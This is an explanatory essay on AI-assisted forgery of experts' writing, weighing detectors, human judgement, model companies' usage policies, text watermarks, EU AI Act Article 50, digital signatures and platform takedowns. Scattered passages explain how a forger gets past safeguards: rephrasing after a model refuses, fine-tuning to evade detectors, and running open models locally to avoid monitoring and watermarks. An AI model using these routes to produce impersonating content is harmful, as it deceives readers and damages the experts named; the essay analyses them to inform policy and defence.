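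An expert's own writing can also be mistaken for an imitation if the expert used AI to edit it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a model lightly edited researchers' own abstracts. One detector, Pangram, flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts, and another, GPTZero, flagged 38% to 49%. Among abstracts the study left unedited, neither detector flagged any from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent flags may be mistakes, but many are probably correct because researchers had started using chatbots by then.

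Even a perfect detector of AI prose would provide little evidence of forgery if many experts used AI to write. If forgers always use a model and 15% of genuine expert essays also contain AI prose, finding AI prose has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.15 ≈ 7 in favour of forgery. The ratio would fall to 2 if half of all experts drafted with AI, and to 1 if they all did. A watermark has the same limitation, because it also shows only that a model produced the words.

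Light editing also makes the detectors' verdicts less consistent. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero classed about 3% of human-written, AI-polished peer reviews as entirely AI-written. That is far below the rate for abstracts, partly because it excludes reviews that the detectors called mixed. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) suggest why edited text is hard to classify. Across eight models and five kinds of writing, AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary and less predictable wording than human text. AI editing increased variety only slightly and made the wording more predictable, so measures of style were much worse at distinguishing edited text from human text than at distinguishing AI-generated text from human text.

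Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones, and the share of human-written texts they wrongly flagged varied widely. If Calder wrote an essay without AI and hired an editor, the edits could raise its AI score on one detector and lower it on another.

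Fine-tuning also helps a forger avoid AI detection. In the literary experiment, Pangram missed almost all of the fine-tuned excerpts and GPTZero missed every one. Those were 2025 versions, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a "human" result is poor evidence that an essay is genuine, especially for an author whose complete works are available to train on.

### What human readers can tell

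Calder's friends and colleagues know how she writes, and the agency's readers don't. But even people who know the target are weak detectors. In Shi and colleagues' chat experiment, the real person passed 70.5% of the time and the best fine-tuned imitation 44%. When an acquaintance says "that's definitely her", the likelihood ratio against such an imitation is

0.705 / 0.44 ≈ 1.6

and against the best prompted imitation, which passed 25% of the time, it is about 2.8. For comparison, the software reached about 18 at a distance of 0.20, although that figure comes from 700-word reviews by people who weren't imitating anyone, and the acquaintances had only three minutes of chat. Specialists in Daniel Dennett's work had more to go on than most readers ever will, and they still missed his answer about half the time.

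Readers without that knowledge often disagree. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which of two excerpts was closer to an author's style, trained writers agreed moderately well, scoring 0.54 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers scored 0.10 to 0.26. Most visitors to a health website have none of Calder's own writing to compare the essay with, so they can only judge whether it sounds like a toxicologist.

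An imitation that verification software rejects can still fool people. Zeng and Nini did not test human readers, but they warn that texts their software rejected might convince a victim's family or colleagues. Gupta and Ishihara make the same point about their weaker models. Almost nobody runs verification software on an article about cleaning products, so the agency's essay only has to convince an editor and some hurried readers. The software becomes useful later, if Calder finds the essay and someone disputes her denial that she wrote it.

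Colleagues can follow the essay's argument, which the software can't do because it strips out nouns and verbs before it starts. Another toxicologist might notice at once that the essay applies a factory limit to a kitchen floor, and might remember Calder arguing against that. An agency could avoid this by asking the model for a more careful essay, but only if it knew about the objection. If the case reached a court, Calder's dated letter to the regulator would probably help her more than a distance of 0.30.

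## Consent, labels, signatures and takedown

Calder's letter to the regulator can help her only after the essay is out and people have started to believe it. Other safeguards could act sooner, when the agency asks a model for the essay, when the model writes it, when the website decides whether to run it, and when a platform shows it to readers. Each stops some forgers, mostly careless ones.

### What the model companies forbid

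Anyone who uses a commercial model agrees to its maker's rules. The current rules are Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | Bans it when it falsely attributes content or misleads people about its origin | Bans "impersonation" without defining it, and any use of a likeness without consent that "could confuse authenticity" | Bans it when the user hides it in order to deceive, whether the person is living or dead |
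| Hiding who paid | Bans it for messages meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers | Has no general rule | Has no general rule |
| Exceptions | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction | Approved partners, case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, and large public benefits |

All three companies forbid the forged byline. Google also bans misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health, which would cover an invented doctor. Google's phrase "living or dead" would cover Carl Sagan. None of the three companies forbids an unsigned essay in Calder's style.

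Only Anthropic clearly forbids hiding the trade association's money. The rule is in a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited these campaigns, but in rules scattered across several sections. It also reports that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The new section also bars customers from planting content that misrepresents who wrote it in places where search engines and AI systems will find it. That matters if chatbots defer to experts as readily as the small models in earlier tests did.

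OpenAI's closest thing to a rule on hidden advocacy is its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which prohibit fake endorsements, testimonials and comments. But OpenAI defines campaigning as advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, which excludes advocacy about a degreaser. Its separate ban on lobbying might apply if the association wanted the essay to sway the regulator. For software that acts on a user's behalf, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits false testimonials and impersonating anyone "without consent or legal right".

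These rules cover what customers do, but the companies mostly see what customers type. The agency can ask for a favourable essay that opens with the dose and keeps its sentences short, then add Calder's name in a word processor. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives two contrasting examples. The model should refuse to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and offer help with an appeal instead. It should write a persuasive speech for a political candidate, because the speech addresses a broad audience. A request to defend a degreaser resembles the request for a speech unless the agency mentions the byline.

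Companies also watch how customers behave over time. Anthropic can limit or close an account, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using both automated systems and human reviewers. This monitoring should work better against a network of fake accounts than against a single essay, which leaves no pattern to detect.

A forger can avoid these safeguards by running an open model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT user apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose wider operation impersonated US officials to intimidate critics. The operation also used locally run models, and its campaign against a prime minister seems to have gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

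### Whether models follow the rules

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models against the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short prompts with a model's help and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer from 1 to 7, counting only 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

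They give no separate figure for impersonation. The prompts cover 225 clauses, or between two and three prompts per clause, which is too few to measure how a model handles any one of them. They are also everyday requests, whereas an agency that wants a forgery can rephrase and try again. If a model refused such a request 87% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting at least one essay in five attempts would be

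1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again, but a refusal delays the agency by only a minute.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, gave similar results. It checked 16 models from six companies against written rules for model behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice. Both models are now old. A more direct test would be to ask current models for essays under real experts' names, vary how openly the request reveals the plan, and count the essays they write.

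### How a watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and normally a random number decides which one the model writes. A watermarking program instead calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation.

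The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple version in 2022. For each candidate word, the program uses the key to calculate a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives the word a probability p, the program picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the program writes "grey". In the next sentence the preceding words and the values of r are different, and over many sentences the program still picks "overcast" 60% of the time. The watermark therefore doesn't change how often the model uses each word.

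Someone with the key can check a text by recalculating r for each word. If a person wrote the text without the key, r averages 0.5. In watermarked text, a word that the model had probability p of choosing has an average r of 1 / (1 + p). That is 0.67 for a word the model would have chosen half the time, and 0.5 where only one word would do. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so that word adds no evidence of a watermark. Factual passages and code have weaker watermarks because they often leave the model little choice of words.

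Length matters too. Suppose a marked text averages 0.6. In unmarked text, chance moves the average away from 0.5 by about 0.29 / √n for n words:

- for a 25-word comment, about 0.058, so 0.6 could easily be luck
- for a 400-word essay, about 0.014, so 0.6 is almost seven times the usual variation

Claude uses a related method, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google DeepMind had tested it on some of its chatbot's users, whose ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses did not differ significantly. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark on 14 August 2026 and has since extended it to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of those older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

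Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, and a complete rewrite removes it. A watermark shows that Claude probably took part, but not who asked it to or whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Other companies' models have different keys, so a test for Claude's watermark would miss text they produced. Finding Claude's watermark would be good evidence against a claim that Calder wrote every word herself, but not against a claim that she approved a draft.

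She couldn't run the test herself at the moment. Anthropic has opened detection to selected organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, so she would probably have to persuade one of them to check.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Anthropic adopted its watermark because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency duties for AI systems and has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

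Three of the duties affect borrowed authority, as set out in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*:

- Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it.
- Organisations and professionals that use AI must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

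The duties also apply to foreign suppliers if people use the output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, but not text. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, the person shown only has to be someone who could plausibly exist. An AI-made video of the invented endocrinologist Elizabeth Hartman would therefore need a label, although she has no right of publicity to enforce. The Act does not apply to people who post deepfakes for private purposes, but an affiliate who regularly earns money from them counts as a professional.

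The degreaser essay would fall under the rule on text because consumer safety and public health are both on the Commission's list of public-interest subjects. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* notes that the list doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing, so a plain advertisement for the degreaser might be exempt from a duty that applies to the essay.

However, the essay needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge, or an editor with real power to reject it, has checked its substance and not just its spelling, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that any material change by AI after the editor signs off cancels the exception. A health website with a conscientious editor could therefore publish the essay unlabelled under Calder's name without breaking Article 50. The exception makes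 sense for newspapers, whose editors answer for errors, but an editor can check the toxicology carefully without asking whether Calder wrote the essay.

A label wouldn't solve Calder's problem. The Commission's guidelines say that marks concern how content was made, not who made it. "Written with the help of AI" above Calder's byline would suggest that she had used a chatbot. The guidelines also say that labelling illegal content doesn't make it legal, so a correctly labelled forgery can still be defamatory or infringe her rights.

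### The burden on honest users

The main complaint about marks and labels is that they restrict the wrong people. Barnes & Thornburg point out that Claude's users can't turn the watermark off. A forger can avoid it by choosing a model that has none. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* confirms that open-source systems must comply with Article 50 too, but someone who runs a model privately can remove the code that adds the marks.

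The Commission counts AI translation as standard editing, which suppliers don't have to mark. Claude marks its translations anyway, because it chooses every word. If a toxicologist writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the entire English text is marked, even though every idea in it is hers.

Suppose that one essay in 100 is a forgery, that half of forgers avoid the watermark, and that 15% of honest experts use AI heavily enough to leave one. Of 10,000 essays, 50 forgeries and 1,485 honest essays would carry a mark:

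50 / (50 + 1,485) ≈ 3%

A publisher that treated the mark as a sign of forgery would be wrong 97 times out of 100. These rates are invented, but as with authorship tests, most alarms can be false when forgeries are rare.

Watermarks are invisible, free and anonymous, so they don't harm an honest user unless someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. They also catch people who paste a chatbot's answer straight into a website, as a hurried forger would. The duty to label takes more work, because someone has to decide what needs a label and keep records of who reviewed what. Stephenson Harwood advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors.

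### How experts can prove what is theirs

Experts could use digital signatures to mark what they have approved, instead of marking what machines write. Calder's software would create two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she posts on her university page. To sign an essay, the software reduces it to a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma, then combines the code with the private key to make the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to this exact text. Nobody can make a signature that passes this check without the private key.

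Companies already sign images. When Claude produces a picture, it attaches a signed note under an industry standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use. A screenshot of the picture doesn't carry the note. Signed text has the same weakness, since copying a paragraph from a web page leaves the signature behind.

A valid signature is strong evidence that Calder approved the text. What a missing one means depends on her habits. If a forger can never sign and she signs a share s of what she really publishes, the likelihood ratio of a missing signature in favour of forgery is

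1 / (1 − s)

The ratio is only 2 if Calder signs half her work, but 20 if she signs 95%. Signing therefore protects experts who do it almost every time, but does little for a family doctor who often forgets. It would also make it harder for Calder to disown an essay she regrets, though she could say that someone stole her key. A signature does not show whether she used AI or who paid her.

Publishers can get most of the benefit by asking the named expert. Before running the essay, the health website could email Calder the final text at the address on her university's site, not one supplied by the agency, which would answer the email itself. The editor can ask in the same email whether she approves the text, whether she used AI and whether anyone paid her. If the website publishes 20 outside essays a month and each email takes five minutes, the check takes 100 minutes a month. The check fails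 when the publisher is part of the fraud, as the journal that used Diomidis Spinellis's name appears to have been.

Companies that build products around experts could check those products before anyone complains. *Is This Real?* recommends testing before release, filters on what users enter and what the system produces, and a set procedure for complaints. Grammarly would have found the problem by searching Expert Review's output for the names of living people.

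### Detection and removal on platforms

Platforms have built their tools to detect faces. In October 2025 YouTube began offering creators in its partner programme a system that looks for their likeness in other people's videos. Creators prove their identity with an official document and a video selfie, then review the matches and ask YouTube to remove fakes. This spares them much of the searching that John Mearsheimer's office had to do, but it can't find essays that imitate an expert's writing. The nearest equivalent for text is a search alert on the expert's name, which would find a byline but miss a description that doesn't name the expert, such as "the toxicologist who led the state's solvent survey".

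Reporting routes have similar gaps. Google has a complaint form for people whose likeness someone has generated or altered with Google's AI tools. The form covers only images and videos, so a professor could not use it to report an essay forged in their name with Gemini. It is also open only to adults with a personal Google account in regions where Google offers selfie checks.

The Digital Services Act requires hosts in the EU to at least process notices of illegal content, and under the Commission's guidelines, an AI label should not influence their decisions. The speed of their response matters as much as the decision. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images, including deepfakes. No similar federal deadline covers false medical endorsements, and TikTok took more than six weeks to ban the account that posted fakes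 of David Taylor-Robinson.

Suppose a video gets half of its remaining views each week. The share of its eventual audience that has seen it after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/7)

or 18% after two days and 99% after 44 days, roughly the time between the first warning about Taylor-Robinson and the ban. Videos vary a great deal in how quickly people lose interest, and the clock starts when the forger posts the video, not when the expert finds it. Still, removal after six weeks mostly protects the expert's reputation with people who look her up later. It does little for the original audience.

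### Journals, newspapers and medical bodies

Medical journals ask for more than any platform does. The ICMJE sets four conditions for authorship and tells authors to disclose how they used AI. On its disclosure form, authors report who funded the work and any other relevant payments and interests from the past three years. If Calder's essay were a journal article, she would have to approve the final version, explain how she used the model and name the association.

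These rules rely on authors to tell the truth, and the Monsanto review shows how little readers can learn from an acknowledgment. The ICMJE also cannot make journals follow its advice.

Newspapers depend more on the judgement of individual editors. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells its members to label sponsored content prominently and to keep news distinct from advertising. A careful newspaper following those principles would not run the essay if the editor knew about the money, but Calder's name makes an editor less likely to ask about it.

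The World Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors from letting commercial interests affect their judgement and requires any advertising they do to be factual. A doctor who secretly sold an endorsement could face discipline, but an agency that steals a doctor's name has no medical licence to lose. Codes like this therefore do more against hidden payment than against forgery.

### Four questions

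The different rules can be reduced to four questions about any text or video that uses a real expert's name:

1. Did the expert consent?
2. Is the AI authorship visible where the name appears?
3. Are the views the expert's own?
4. Does the message name whoever paid for it?

The wording of the AI question excludes a notice on a support page, such as the one Casey Newton found for Grammarly.

The parody column in which Calder recommends degreaser as a salad dressing was written without Calder's consent and does not express Calder's views, and it may not mention AI. These failings do little harm as long as the heading labels the column as satire. Payment still matters, because readers would want to know if a solvent maker had commissioned the column to ridicule a scientist who criticised its product.

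The Dennett experiment does better because Dennett cooperated, the researchers said plainly that a model wrote the answers, and no sponsor chose them. The experiment was meant to find out how closely the model's views matched his, and some were absurdly different. The answer about chimpanzees would be misleading if someone copied it into an article on animal welfare without saying that a model wrote it. A historian who simulated Charles Darwin in the same way could not get his consent.

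A licensed clone of Calder has her consent, and European law requires the company to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The company might also have to follow its AI supplier's rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* require express consent before anyone uses one of its voice tools to reproduce a person's voice. Anthropic wants a qualified person to review individual medical advice before a user receives it, which would be hard to manage for a doctor's clone with many users. General information is exempt, and most answers about degreasers would probably qualify.

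The clone's weak point is that it doesn't always give her views; in the earlier example, it matched her verdict four times out of five. The company could improve on that by having the clone quote and date her statements wherever they exist, and label its guesses. The company would also have to disclose any commission beside the recommendation.

The forged degreaser essay fails on all four questions. An essay would pass if the association approached Calder openly, a model drafted the text, she corrected the passage about toddlers and signed it, and a note beside her name said that the association paid and that she used AI. Readers should still take the fee into account, which the note lets them do.

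Each safeguard can enforce only some of the answers:

| Safeguard | Consent | Visible AI authorship | Expert's own views | Named payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model companies' rules | If the company notices the forgery | Mainly for chatbots | No | Anthropic only, for messages meant to influence the public or officials |
| Watermark | No | Only to people with access to a detector | No | No |
| Article 50 | No | Yes, except for text that a person has properly reviewed | No | No |
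| Digital signature | Yes | No | Yes, when she signed | No |
| Email from the publisher | Yes | If the editor asks | Yes | If the editor asks and the expert knows |
| Removal by a platform | After publication | Some platforms add labels | No | No |
| Medical journals' rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the authors are honest |

The column on views is mostly empty because only Calder knows what she thinks. Safeguards that work without contacting her, including all automated ones, can't establish her views. Consumer and advertising law already requires sponsors to disclose payment, so the gap in disclosure is mostly in enforcement.

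### Objections to requiring all four

Requiring consent for every imitation would give experts a veto over their critics, as a very broad right of publicity would. Even a scholar who used a simulation to show that someone's theory leads to absurd conclusions would need permission. Dead experts could not consent, and their heirs might consent for the wrong reasons. It would be safer to require consent only where a reasonable reader would take the words for the expert's own, which is close to how an English court treated a newspaper's parody of Alan Clark's diaries.

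If nearly every expert drafts with a model, a rule requiring visible AI authorship could become useless, because the label will be no more informative than a note that the author used a word processor. Until then, the rule could even do harm, since honest experts who label their work may look less trustworthy than forgers who don't. The EU's exception for reviewed text partly addresses these problems, and the rule could include a similar one by requiring a label only when the expert has not reviewed the words.

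The requirement that the views be the expert's own is the hardest to meet honestly. People change their minds, and Dennett wished he had worded one of his own answers differently. A strict version of the requirement would ban every clone that writes new sentences, including some that might help people who can't afford an expert's time, while a lax version would leave customers guessing which answers the expert would reject.

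Naming the payer also has drawbacks. American courts protect anonymous political leaflets, partly because unpopular groups may face retaliation if they sign them. Readers may also dismiss a sound argument because of who funded it. Money can pass through several organisations before it reaches the writer, so the name disclosed may mean nothing to readers. These objections are weaker when a message borrows an expert's standing than when it relies on its own arguments. The solvent makers could publish their case anonymously without Calder's name, and readers would know to be wary of it.
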